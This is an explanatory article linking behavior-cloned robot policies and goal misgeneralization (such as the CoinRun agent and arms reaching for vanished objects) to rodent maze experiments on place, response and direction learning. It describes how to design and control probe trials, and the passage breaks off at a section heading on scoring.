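# What agents trained on demonstrations learn: testing for goals and habits with methods from maze research

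## Copying a demonstrator and learning a maze: the shared problem

Imitation learning trains a robot or software agent on recordings of someone doing a task, adjusting the agent until it does what the person did. The agent often does the recorded task well, but it is harder to tell what it has learned. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested simulated robot arms on the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". With the bottle in its usual position, the arm fetched it. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to that position and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they moved an object even slightly, the arm headed for the object's old position.

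The models in this study succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the standard version of LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". But memorizing a sequence of movements differs from memorizing a layout, and either could explain why a hand closes on an empty spot. Psychologists who ran rats through mazes in the 1940s argued over much the same distinction and designed experiments to separate the two.

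### What behavior cloning optimizes

A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task, containing the robot's sensor readings and the demonstrator's action at each moment. A policy is the learned mapping from an agent's observations, plus any instruction, to its actions. It usually outputs a probability for each possible action, not a single choice. Behavior cloning fits a policy to demonstrations by supervised learning, with the demonstrator's action as the label, much as an image classifier is fitted to labeled photographs. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits the method to Pomerleau (1991).

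Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the agent has observed so far, $g$ is the task condition (such as an instruction), $a$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expectation is an average over the recorded moments. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that moment is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. This loss is called the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Some policies use other losses, such as regression or the objectives of diffusion models, but these also compare the policy's output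 with recorded actions.

The formula has no term for the outcome, so whether the bottle ended up in the basket affects the loss only insofar as the demonstrator's actions put it there. The variable $g$ is another input, like the pixels, rather than a goal in the sense that matters here. No term ties the words "salad dressing" to the bottle rather than to the patch of table under it.

Suppose the bottle stands at the same spot in every demonstration. One policy finds the bottle in the camera image and reaches for it. Another maps the words "salad dressing" to a stored position and reaches there. Both can give the same probabilities to the recorded actions, in which case their losses are equal and the training objective does not favor either. More demonstrations of the same kind don't distinguish the two policies. Neither does the usual precaution of holding some demonstrations back for testing,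 because the bottle stands at the same spot in those too.

In real data, objects shift slightly from one recording to the next, so a policy that went to one fixed point and closed its gripper blindly would sometimes miss. In LIBERO, though, the shifts between training and test are so small that Zhou and colleagues call them visually imperceptible. A policy could handle shifts of that size by going to the usual spot and correcting over the last few centimeters. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about vision-language-action models, which are robot policies usually built on a pretrained model of images and text. In familiar scenes, a model makes the same reach whether it locates the named object or recalls its usual position, so training does little to favor one over the other.

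Behavior cloning can also fail outside the recordings through accumulated errors. The policy acts in sequence, so a small error, such as a slightly crooked grasp, can carry it into a situation that no demonstrator ever recorded, where its next action may be worse still. Gao and colleagues point out that a low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself. The arm that closed on air failed differently, by making a practiced movement to a definite spot where there was no bottle.

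### Competent, but after the wrong thing

In machine learning, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known example is a video game called CoinRun.

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand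 end of the level.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. However, the training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lies ahead, and the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell. The same training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in one agent, moving right in its behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

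The agent may not have disregarded the coin as completely as the story suggests. An agent that runs through a level will often bump into a coin by accident, so a raw success rate is nearly impossible to interpret here without the accidental rate. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, reports that a standard trained agent picked up the coin in about 59 percent of test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come simply from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their trained agent missed the real one slightly less often than that estimate implied, so the coin may have weakly attracted it.

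There is better evidence that the training levels caused the failure. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of them, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, after which the agent could handle coins placed anywhere. So the agent was able to learn to pursue coins, but the original levels didn't require it to.

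An agent with the wrong goal and an incompetent agent both score low, so telling them apart takes some care. In CoinRun this is fairly easy, because an incompetent agent dies or gets stuck, while one with the wrong goal reaches the end of the level without the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more general check, scoring the trained policies again by the goal they are suspected of pursuing, which played no part in their training. A policy that scores badly on the intended goal but well on the suspected one is still competent.

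Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal version. Take the agent's path through the new environment, $\tau$, and ask which of two stories makes it more probable. In the first, something is pursuing some reward $R$ out of a set of candidates; in the second, a mechanism $d$ is running with no goal at all:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

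The two $\eta$ terms are prior weights, set before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low but, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The sums are intractable for large problems, and sensible priors over goals are hard to write down, so the definition is more useful for clarifying the term than for diagnosing real robots.

The method did work in a small grid of squares. The researchers tested one policy that had learned to reach a fixed goal square. When they moved the goal, the policy went efficiently to the old square. The calculated probability that this behavior was goal-directed was 0.9999, so the failure counted as pursuing the wrong goal. Another policy had memorized the path from one start to one goal. When they moved the start, it got stuck. The probability was about 0.07, so this failure counted as incompetence.

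Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, so it tried things out and training adjusted it toward whatever earned more reward. Imitation has the same problem because its training situations can also leave several aims equally successful. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned as much reward as going for the coin. Similarly, an agent that reaches for a particular spot matches the demonstrator as well as one that reaches for the bottle, if the bottle is always on that spot. If anything, behavior cloning gives less reason to expect that an agent will learn the intended goal, because the cloning loss doesn't depend on any outcome, whereas the CoinRun reward did depend on the coin and the agent still learned something else.

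Applying the definition to a cloned policy requires two adjustments, however. The definition mentions low reward, and a cloned policy has no reward, so someone else has to state what the demonstrator was trying to do. The recordings don't show which goal that was. A demonstrator who meant "clear whatever is standing here" would have produced the same recordings as one who meant "fetch the salad dressing", but would have counted taking the soup as a success. The second adjustment concerns skill. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent tends to memorize action sequences, which fail when anything changes. Robot demonstrations often vary little, so a cloned arm that reaches for an empty spot may be competently heading for a location, or it may be replaying a movement.

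### The rat at the choice point

A hungry rat placed in a maze with food always at the same end will learn to run there. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists agreed on this but disputed what the rat learned. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the dispute. Clark Hull held that learning consisted of habits. When an animal responds to a stimulus and the response leads to food, its hunger eases and the link between that stimulus and that response gets a little stronger. After enough repetitions, the stimulus triggers the response automatically, even in an animal that is no longer very hungry. Edward Tolman held that the animal learned how things in its surroundings relate to one another, knowledge he called a cognitive map. The animal therefore came to expect food in a certain location and could work out which movements would get it there.

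Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation" when applied to animals. As a safeguard, he recommended picturing the animal as a "self-maintaining robot" with parts as different from flesh and blood as possible. A cloned policy maps observations to actions, but that mapping can be complicated, so the policy isn't necessarily Hull's kind of learner. The network may or may not compute the bottle's position between receiving the camera image and sending the motor command, and the format of its training data doesn't determine which.

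In an ordinary maze, Hull's and Tolman's accounts predict the same behavior. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a plus-shaped maze to distinguish them. Rats started from the north or south arm, and food could be in the east or west arm. To find the food reliably, one group had to learn a place rule, going to the same location in the room from either start, while the other had to learn a response rule, making the same turn from either start. The table shows both tasks and a third that another laboratory devised two years later.

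| Task | Rat starts from | Food is in | What finds the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place learning (1946) | north or south | one fixed arm, say west | going to that location |
| Response learning (1946) | north or south | west after a north start, east after a south start | turning right |
| Dual-solution (1948) | always the same arm, say north | always the same arm, say west | either |

Tolman's supporters expected the place group to learn faster, and Hull's expected the response group to. The place group learned much faster. Tolman and his colleagues accepted that a rat can acquire either disposition, but they concluded that orienting toward the goal "is simpler and more primitive than the disposition to make right turns". (A rat in the place group might also have been running west, as a compass direction, without regard to any particular spot; the next section takes up that third reading.)

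Inferring "more primitive" from "learned faster" requires assuming that whichever kind of learning comes more quickly is more natural, an assumption Goodman reports as common at the time. Even if that is true, the experiment measured how easily rats learn a rule when no other rule works. It did not show which rule a rat adopts when both work, as they do for almost any animal in an ordinary maze and for a robot whose demonstrators always found the bottle in the same spot.

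Hugh Blodgett, who had taken his doctorate under Tolman, and his co-author McCutchan addressed the second question directly in 1948. In their dual-solution task, the start and the food stayed in the same places, so a rat could succeed by learning either a place or a turn, and its training runs would look the same. The surroundings looked uniform except for one landmark, a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze. After training, the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room for a probe trial, a test in which the rival rules predict different choices. A rat that had steered by the disc should now enter the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned a turn should make the same turn as before.

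Most of the rats made the same turn. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the response disposition was stronger under their conditions, whereas Tolman's group had reported the reverse.

The two experiments used different measures and different rooms, so neither refutes the other. Goodman also describes a weakness in the 1948 probe. With only one landmark in view, a rat could follow it without having a map. The rat may have learned only to run toward a shiny disc, which is the sort of habit Hull had in mind. A robot that learned the equivalent would have an object rule (go to the same thing, wherever it is now), not a place rule.

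Another problem was that the rats still started from the same arm, so the old turn led to the old location. A rat that recognized the location without the disc, perhaps from a noise in the corridor, would have behaved just like a rat that had learned a turn. The uniform surroundings made this less likely but did not rule it out. Later versions of the task fixed both problems by filling the room with landmarks, keeping them in place, and starting the rat from the opposite arm. If a rat is trained from the north with food in the west and then starts from the south, it ends up in the east if it repeats its right turn, and must turn left to return to where the food was.

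The argument lasted about a decade and ended without a winner, because the rule rats preferred depended on the conditions of the experiment.

### Why "place" does not mean "goal"

In that last version of the probe, returning to the old place is the impressive result. The rat never ran from the south arm in training, and to get back to the west it has to turn the opposite way from the turn that always brought it food. Something it knows about the room must have overridden a well-practiced movement, which is why Tolman's side counted place learning as evidence of flexible knowledge.

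The robot starts where it always has, and its instruction names the salad dressing. The bottle is in plain view, some way to the left of its usual position. If the hand goes to the bottle's usual position, the robot has gone back to a place, as the clever rat did, and has failed. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the six models they tested did this almost every time.

Heading for the same location suggests pursuit of the goal in the maze but is a mistake in the robot test, because the experimenter moved different things. In the maze, the rat's start changed and the food stayed where it was, so heading for that location was the closest the rat could come to heading for the food. In the robot test, the start stayed the same and the target object moved, so heading for the old location no longer led to the object. A reader who applies the maze labels directly to robots, taking "place" to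 mean understanding and "response" to mean mere habit, will mistake the arm's error for flexible knowledge.

The arm's failure fits a response rule as well as a place rule. The arm started from the same position as before, so the old movement still led to the old location, as it did for Blodgett and McCutchan's rats. Telling the two rules apart would require starting the arm from a new position. A place rule is also sometimes what the task requires. A robot told to put a cup back where it came from should go to that location, even if other things have moved.

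## Step one: list the rules that fit the demonstrations

Tolman's place group could find the food on every run either by returning to one spot in the room or by running west. Running west is a direction rule (move the same way relative to the room), which requires no memory of a particular location. The 1946 experiment showed that the place group learned faster than rats trained to make the same turn on every run, but it did not show whether the place group had learned a place or a direction.

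The probe that starts a trained rat from the opposite arm can also leave two rules that fit the rat's choice. If the rat returns to the old location instead of repeating its turn, the experimenter usually credits it with place learning, but a rat that runs in the old compass direction ends up there too. Packard and McGaugh used this probe in 1996 and reported that most rats went to the old place early in training and repeated the old turn later. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues, in *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, object that the early choices may have been directional.

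Before designing a probe, an experimenter needs to write down every rule that would have produced the recorded behavior. A two-way test works by elimination. If a rat doesn't repeat its turn, the experimenter credits the only other rule on the list, even though the rat may have followed one that isn't listed. Similarly, suppose a robot arm starts from a new position and still reaches the bottle. It hasn't replayed its old movement, but it may have gone either to the bottle or to the spot where the bottle usually stands.

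### Separating a turn, a direction and a place

Blodgett and McCutchan, who had run the experiment with the reflective disc, raised the direction objection in 1949 with a third author, Mathews. They also found a way to test it with a T-shaped maze that they could slide and rotate between runs. Suppose the rat runs north up the stem and finds food at the end of the west arm. If the experimenter slides the whole maze west by two arm lengths, the same spot in the room is now at the end of the east arm. The rat still runs north up the stem, but to get back to that spot it now has to turn right and head east, so only the place is the same on both runs. With other combinations of sliding and rotating, the experimenter can keep only the rat's turn constant, or only its direction.

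For some groups of rats, only one of these rules solved the task every time. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues report in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task* that the groups that could rely on a turn or a direction made the fewest errors, and the group that had to rely on the place made the most. For other groups, two or all three of turn, direction and place were constant. Whyte (2009) notes in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that a constant place did not help rats that already had a constant turn or direction. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that location contributed almost nothing in a T-maze, and that Tolman's rats could have been following a direction.

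Skinner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2003, in a T-maze and an open field. They aimed to train each rat until it got 18 of 20 consecutive trials right, but most of the place rats never did.

Skinner's group suspected that the rats may not have noticed they were starting somewhere else, because the view from the start hardly changes when a maze slides sideways. If so, the result is weak evidence against a cognitive map. When the researchers rotated the maze between trials instead, rats learned the place task as quickly as they learned a turn or a direction. Whyte later found the same contrast in a water-filled T-maze with a hidden platform. Only one of eight rats solved the place task within 136 trials when the maze slid, whereas every rat solved it when the maze rotated.

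Even the rats that succeeded may not have learned a place, because a rat with two clearly different starting points can memorize a turn for each, such as "heading north, turn right; heading east, turn left". Whyte discusses this possibility, which also applies to Tolman's 1946 place group because those rats had just two starts. Such a rat would pass every training trial but have no memorized turn for a third start. For an imitation-trained robot with a few fixed starting positions, the list should also include a separate memorized movement for each start.

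### The pool that moved

The Morris water task, from 1981, seemed to be a purer test of whether rats learn places. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just under the surface. The platform stays in one location, but the rat starts from several points around the edge, so no single sequence of movements works every time. Rats soon swim almost straight to the platform from any start, and researchers generally took this to mean that the rats knew its location from the posters, doors and other features of the room.

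In 2007 Hamilton, Akers, Weisend and Sutherland checked by moving the pool. They removed the platform and slid the pool across the room until the platform's old location in the room was in the opposite quarter of the pool. The rats swam to the platform's old position within the pool, which Hamilton's group calls the relative location, and kept searching there. They searched the original point in the room, called the absolute location, no more than they would have searched an arbitrary spot.

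Perhaps rats need more training to learn the platform's location in the room. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) gave 16 rats 240 training trials, roughly six times the usual number, with a probe after every 60. For eight of the rats, they moved the pool 75 cm, half its width, on each probe. All eight went first to the platform's old position relative to the pool, on all four probes. The other eight, whose pool stayed in place, went first to the platform's old location every time.

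Further experiments in the series were designed to encourage place learning. In one, the platform stayed at a fixed point in the room while the pool moved from trial to trial, and the rats still preferred direction. Filling the pool to the brim, so that the wall almost disappeared, did weaken that preference. Rats then showed a modest preference for the absolute location, but it didn't last. In Hamilton and colleagues' follow-up, seven of eight rats preferred the absolute location after 12 trials, and four of eight did after 24. After 36 trials, all eight preferred the relative location.

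People behave similarly. In *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues*, Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) had students use a keyboard to steer through a virtual pool. When the researchers moved the pool, seven of the nine participants went straight to the relative location and one went to the absolute location.

Hamilton and colleagues offer two explanations for what the rats and students learn. They may learn a direction, using the room to set their heading and the pool wall to judge how far to go. Or they may learn a location in the pool, using the room only to tell one side of the pool from the other. Some of the brain evidence fits the second explanation. Place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is at a particular spot, tend to stay tied to the apparatus when an experimenter slides it across a room. The behavior of rats that had only sat on the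 platform, and never swum to it in that room, fits too. They also favored the platform's location relative to the pool, though they had not practiced swimming in any direction there.

Moving the pool therefore ruled out a fixed point in the room as the main guide and left two rules that predict the same search. "Place" is an incomplete description unless it specifies what the place is measured from. The same ambiguity can arise with a robot, which might remember a location relative to the room, the table or its own base.

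### Four rules and three probes

Suppose a plus-shaped maze has a barrier across the arm opposite the start, so that a rat can only go east or west. In training, the rat always starts in the south arm and turns left to reach a marked cup of food, which always stands in the west arm. Four rules fit every training run: turn left (response), go west (direction), go to the same spot in the room (place), and go to the marked cup (object).

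Probe A starts the rat in the north arm and changes nothing else. Probe B keeps the south start but slides the maze west, so the end of the east arm lies at the trained spot. The cup stays in the west arm. Probe C keeps the trained maze position and start but puts the cup in the east arm. The table shows which arm each rule predicts.

| Rule | A: start in the north | B: slide the maze west | C: put the cup in the east arm |
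|---|---|---|---|
| Response | east | west | west |
| Direction | west | west | west |
| Place | west | east | west |
| Object | west | west | east |

Each row is different, so the three probes together distinguish all four rules. On each probe, one rule predicts a different choice from the other three. For instance, only the place rule predicts that a rat will enter the east arm on probe B.

In principle, two probes would be enough to tell the four rules apart if each combined two changes. In the first, the rat starts in the north and the cup is in the east arm. In the second, the rat starts in the south, the maze has been moved west, and the cup is again in the east arm. The response rule predicts that the rat will go east in the first probe and west in the second. The direction rule predicts west both times, the place rule predicts west and then east, and the object rule predicts east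 both times.

The drawback of using fewer probes is that the experimenter can name a rule for any rat, even one that chose at random. Two probes with two arms have four possible outcomes, and each fits one of the four rules. Three single-change probes have eight possible outcomes, and only four of them fit a rule. If a rat enters the east arm on both A and B, it fits none of the rules, so either the list is missing a rule, the rat switched rules between probes, or it was guessing. A rat choosing at random would fit no rule half the time.

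Changing one thing at a time also makes a surprising choice easier to explain. If a rat switches arms when both its starting point and the cup have moved, either change could be responsible, or the rat may be unsettled by how different everything looks.

The table's evidence for the direction rule is weak, because it consists only of the rat going west every time. No single change can fix this, but a fourth probe can by combining all three. With a north start, a shifted maze and the cup in the east arm, the response, place and object rules all predict east, and only the direction rule predicts west.

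Even then, a rat that follows its own scent along the west arm would behave like a rat that uses a sense of direction to head west. The scent-following rat has learned a part of the apparatus, as in the rival account of the moved pool. To separate these two rules, the experimenter can turn the maze halfway round on its base, so that the old west arm points east, and put the start and the cup back where they were in the room.

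Whyte's thesis shows how much the choice of probe matters with rats. She trained 33 rats to make one turn from one start in the water maze, then gave each group a different probe after 16 trials and again after 64. In the group that started from the opposite side, six of eight rats first repeated their turn after 16 trials. After 64, seven of eight went to the other arm, which fitted both place and direction. On that evidence alone, the rats seem to have moved from a habit to knowledge of a place, the reverse of the order Packard and McGaugh reported.

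The group with the shifted maze makes that reading unlikely. On the late probe, all eight of those rats first entered the arm that fitted the old turn and the old direction, not the one at the old place. Direction is the rule that fits both groups. However, this inference compares different animals, and some of the data are less clear. In a group with both changes, where one arm fitted only the direction rule, the rats' first choices on the late probe split evenly, although they spent more time in that arm. The next step covers how to score a probe when first choice and time disagree, and how many animals or runs are needed.

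### Repeating the last action

A list taken from the maze literature will miss some of the rules that a cloned policy can learn. One is to repeat the last action. Many policies receive a history of recent observations, from which their recent actions can be inferred. In most recordings the next action closely resembles the last one, so this rule predicts it very well.

Suppose the demonstrator's action changes at only 5 of every 100 recorded moments. A policy that always repeats the previous action then matches the recording 95 percent of the time. It is wrong only at the five moments when the action changes, such as when a car pulls away from a traffic light or a gripper closes. When the policy runs by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so it never makes the change it missed. A driving policy that has learned that stopped cars stay stopped may never set off, a failure researchers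 call the inertia problem.

Rats can do something similar. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John Watson let rats practice a maze thoroughly and then shortened some of the alleys. The rats ran into the end walls because each stretch of running had become part of a practiced sequence. That sequence included turns at the proper points, so the rats were following a response rule, unlike a policy that copies its last action, which has no sequence and just continues.

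The wider problem is usually called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Behavior cloning trains a policy to use any input that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not that input caused the action. More information can therefore make a policy perform worse, because the extra input may make the recorded actions easier to predict. De Haan and colleagues found this in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving. They addressed it by identifying the inputs that caused the demonstrator's actions, either by testing policies in the environment or by asking the demonstrator what to do.

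*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrowed the problem to policies that copy the previous action. Knowing the nuisance input in advance allowed a simpler method that learns from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues used the fact that an experimenter can usually choose a system's starting state. Varying that state helps to show which inputs the demonstrator was not responding to, and their algorithm hides those inputs from the policy. They applied it to two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simple arm.

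*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a standing hazard. Each known case has needed either its own fix or a costly general one, in which an expert labels the situations the policy gets into. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

The same paper describes a case of copying that more demonstrations cannot fix. A robot runs an existing policy, and a small extra network learns to correct it from a human operator's actions. The network is trained to output the operator's action minus the existing policy's action. Since it also receives the existing policy's action as an input, it can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying. Copying is therefore part of the exact solution to the training problem, whereas in the driving example it is a side effect of what the recordings happen to contain.

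Copying can also distort the results of a maze-style probe. If an arm drifts slightly to the left at the start and then keeps repeating its last movement, it will end up on the left, and an observer may conclude that it prefers whatever is there. One check is to hold the camera image fixed and change only the history the policy receives. If the output follows the altered history, the policy is copying, at least in that situation.

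The general method is to work out how well each of the policy's inputs could predict the recorded actions by itself. Besides the history, the inputs usually include camera images, joint readings and the instruction. Camera images need splitting further because they show the background as well as the target. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) argues that in a task with a target cube, only the cube's shape and location should determine the next action. But a policy may respond to the surroundings.

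### Coordinates or steps

How a robot's commands work determines what counts as "the same movement." Suppose a hand starts at zero and the bottle stands 30 cm to its left. One robot's recording contains positions (go to 10, go to 20, go to 30), and another's contains steps (move 10 cm left, three times). From the usual start, both recordings bring the hand to the bottle. If the hand starts 10 cm further left, the positions still bring it to the bottle, but the steps take it 10 cm too far.

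Replaying a movement and returning to a place have the same result for the first robot but different results for the second. A step such as "left" can also mean left relative to the room or relative to the hand. The table shows where a blind replay ends in each case.

| Commands | Hand starts 10 cm further left | Hand starts rotated by a quarter turn | Maze rule that the replay resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
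| Positions | at 30 cm | at 30 cm | place |
| Steps along the room's axes | at 40 cm | at 30 cm | direction |
| Steps along the hand's own axes | at 40 cm | 30 cm away, at a right angle to the bottle's direction | response |

Roboticists call the first format absolute and the others delta or relative, though usage varies. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) defines a delta as a step from the pose the robot has reached when the command is sent. It reserves "relative" for policies that output several commands at once and measure them all from the robot's pose at the moment of prediction. The two are the same when a policy outputs one command at a time. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds delta. Anyone planning a probe therefore needs to check the definition as well as the label.

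Feng and colleagues ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots and found that steps consistently beat positions. With one type of policy, switching to steps raised the average progress score on three tasks from 69 to about 90. But they spread the objects evenly over the workspace in both training and testing, so a policy that went to one remembered spot would already have failed in training. Their result is evidence that steps are easier to learn, but not much evidence about which rule a policy learns when the object never moves.

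Tests with altered scenes address the question more directly. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two formats on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with changes to the camera, the robot's starting pose, the layout and other features. Policies using steps succeeded 86 percent of the time overall, compared with 61 percent for policies using positions, but positions did better when the robot's starting pose changed. That is the expected result if the policies partly replay their training, because a replayed position still leads to the right spot if the object hasn't moved. The comparison wasn't designed to test this, and other explanations are possible.

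The choice of axes also seems to matter. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* that most vision-language-action models output commands along fixed world axes. Their model first chooses a local set of axes for each moment, then moves along them. With altered starting poses, it succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the best comparison model. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that steps along the hand's own axes also generalized better to new object positions. A blind replay would miss a moved object in any action format, so a policy that succeeds with moved objects must be using its camera for at least part of the reach.

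A trained policy can do more than replay recorded commands, so the format of its commands doesn't determine which rule it learns. A policy that outputs steps can still return to a remembered place if it can see or sense where its hand is, by working out the remaining distance each time. A policy that outputs positions can locate the bottle in the image and send the hand there. The format does determine which probe is informative. If the commands are steps, starting the arm from a new position shows whether the policy is replaying a movement or returning to a place. If they are positions, the arm ends up at the same spot in both cases, so this test can't tell them apart.

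For a robot with absolute commands, a better test is to move its base but not the table. Absolute positions are usually measured from the base, so if the base moves 10 cm, a blind replay lands 10 cm away from the old spot on the table. A policy that recognizes the spot from its surroundings can correct for the shift. This test works like the moved-pool experiment, with the base in place of the pool wall.

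## Step two: build, run and score a probe trial

Once an experimenter knows which change would separate the rules, the probe can be very short. In *Hippocampus-dependent place learning enables spatial flexibility in C57BL6/N mice* (2012), Kleinknecht, Bedenk and colleagues ran the dual-solution task in a cross-shaped maze filled with water. Twelve mice made 30 training swims from the south arm to a hidden platform in the west arm. The experimenters then removed the platform and started each mouse from the north. Five mice swam to where the platform had been, and seven repeated the left turn from training.

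Twelve guessing mice could easily have produced the same split. These mice had learned the task, though, because each had swum straight to the platform on at least five of six trials that same day. The new start may still have confused them, so that they guessed only on the probe. Ruling that out requires a control, one of several precautions that experimenters have developed for rats and mice. Some of these precautions matter just as much for a network whose weights are frozen, so that it no longer learns.

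### From training to the probe

A fixed training criterion guards against probing an animal that has learned nothing yet. A mouse that guesses between two arms will get at least five of six trials right about 11 percent of the time, so some laboratories set a stricter criterion. In *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy*, rats had to make six correct choices in a row, which a guessing rat does in 1 of 64 sets of six trials. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Forgetting in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* required ten in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by guessing in ten trials. A network also needs a criterion, which should be a success rate on the unchanged task rather than a low training loss.

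The experimenter then changes one factor, and the change has to be new to the subject. Kleinknecht and colleagues trained another group of mice from both the north and south arms. Those mice were used to starting from the north, so the same trial tested only whether they remembered the task. The same problem arises with a cloned policy if the experimenter moves the bottle to a spot where it stood in a few of the demonstrations. Searching the recordings will catch this.

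Removing the platform withheld feedback. If it had stayed in the west arm, the mice that returned there would have escaped the water and the others would have learned they were wrong, which would have spoiled any later probe. But animals also learn from a maze with no platform. *Conditional deletion of TRPC1 channel modulates synaptic plasticity* uses repeated probes without a platform to measure extinction, the fading of a learned behavior that is no longer rewarded. An experimenter can therefore probe an animal only a few times. The melamine study instead gave rats food on the probe whichever arm they chose.

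A network with frozen weights learns nothing from a probe, so the experimenter can run thousands of them whatever the outcome. The experimenter should still clear the policy's record of recent observations and put every object back between probes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, starts each job from whatever state the previous job left and warns against treating the jobs in one run as independent observations.

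Counterbalancing guards against preferences that have nothing to do with the task. Many rodents favor one side. *Antioxidant Treatment with N-acetyl Cysteine* first measured which way each mouse preferred to turn, then trained it to turn the other way. In *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks*, half the rats always found food in the west and half in the east. A fixed preference can also look like good memory. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* (d’Isa, Comi and Leocani, 2021) describes a test that counts repeatedly moving to a different arm as evidence that a mouse remembers where it has been. In a three-armed maze, a brain-damaged mouse that always turns left will keep changing arms without remembering anything.

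Freezing a network's weights doesn't remove such preferences. A robot arm may reach more easily to one side, or its pretraining data may include more bottles than soup cans. To control for this, experimenters can train some networks with the target on the left and others with it on the right, and vary which object is the target. Starting the hand midway between the two spots makes them equally close.

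Stray cues can also spoil a probe trial. Kleinknecht and colleagues stirred the water and wiped the walls after each trial to remove scent trails, and the experimenter stood still behind the start arm to avoid revealing the platform's position. In a physical test, though not in simulation, a network's camera may pick up a tape mark on the table or an operator leaning toward the correct object.

With real robots, the operator's expectations can also affect the results. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator didn't know which policy was running. The study ran every policy in random order on one starting arrangement before moving to the next, so any gradual change in the lighting or wear on the robot affected all the policies about equally.

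### Two controls

An unchanged control repeats the training situation in the same session as the probes. In animals, it shows whether they have forgotten the task or lost interest. A frozen network does neither, but it still needs this control because someone may have knocked the camera or loaded the wrong weights.

The second control is as unfamiliar as the probe, but all the rules still predict the same choice. For the twelve mice, it could have been a swim from the usual south arm with a strange pattern on its walls. Both the old turn and the old location would still have led west. If the mice had then scattered between the arms, novelty alone would have been enough to disrupt them, and we could infer little about their rules from the seven-to-five split. In a swap test, where the bottle and the soup exchange positions, the matching control exchanges two other objects of similar size and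 leaves the bottle in place.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using altered LIBERO scenes. It separates nuisance changes, which shouldn't affect what the robot does, from counterfactual changes such as swaps, which should. Both of the vision-language-action models tested succeeded more often under every nuisance condition than under any counterfactual condition in the same group of tasks. Swapping objects or changing the task cut success by at least 42 percentage points. General fragility could explain this pattern only if the counterfactual scenes also looked stranger, so the two kinds of change should alter the image by similar amounts.

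### Scoring the choice

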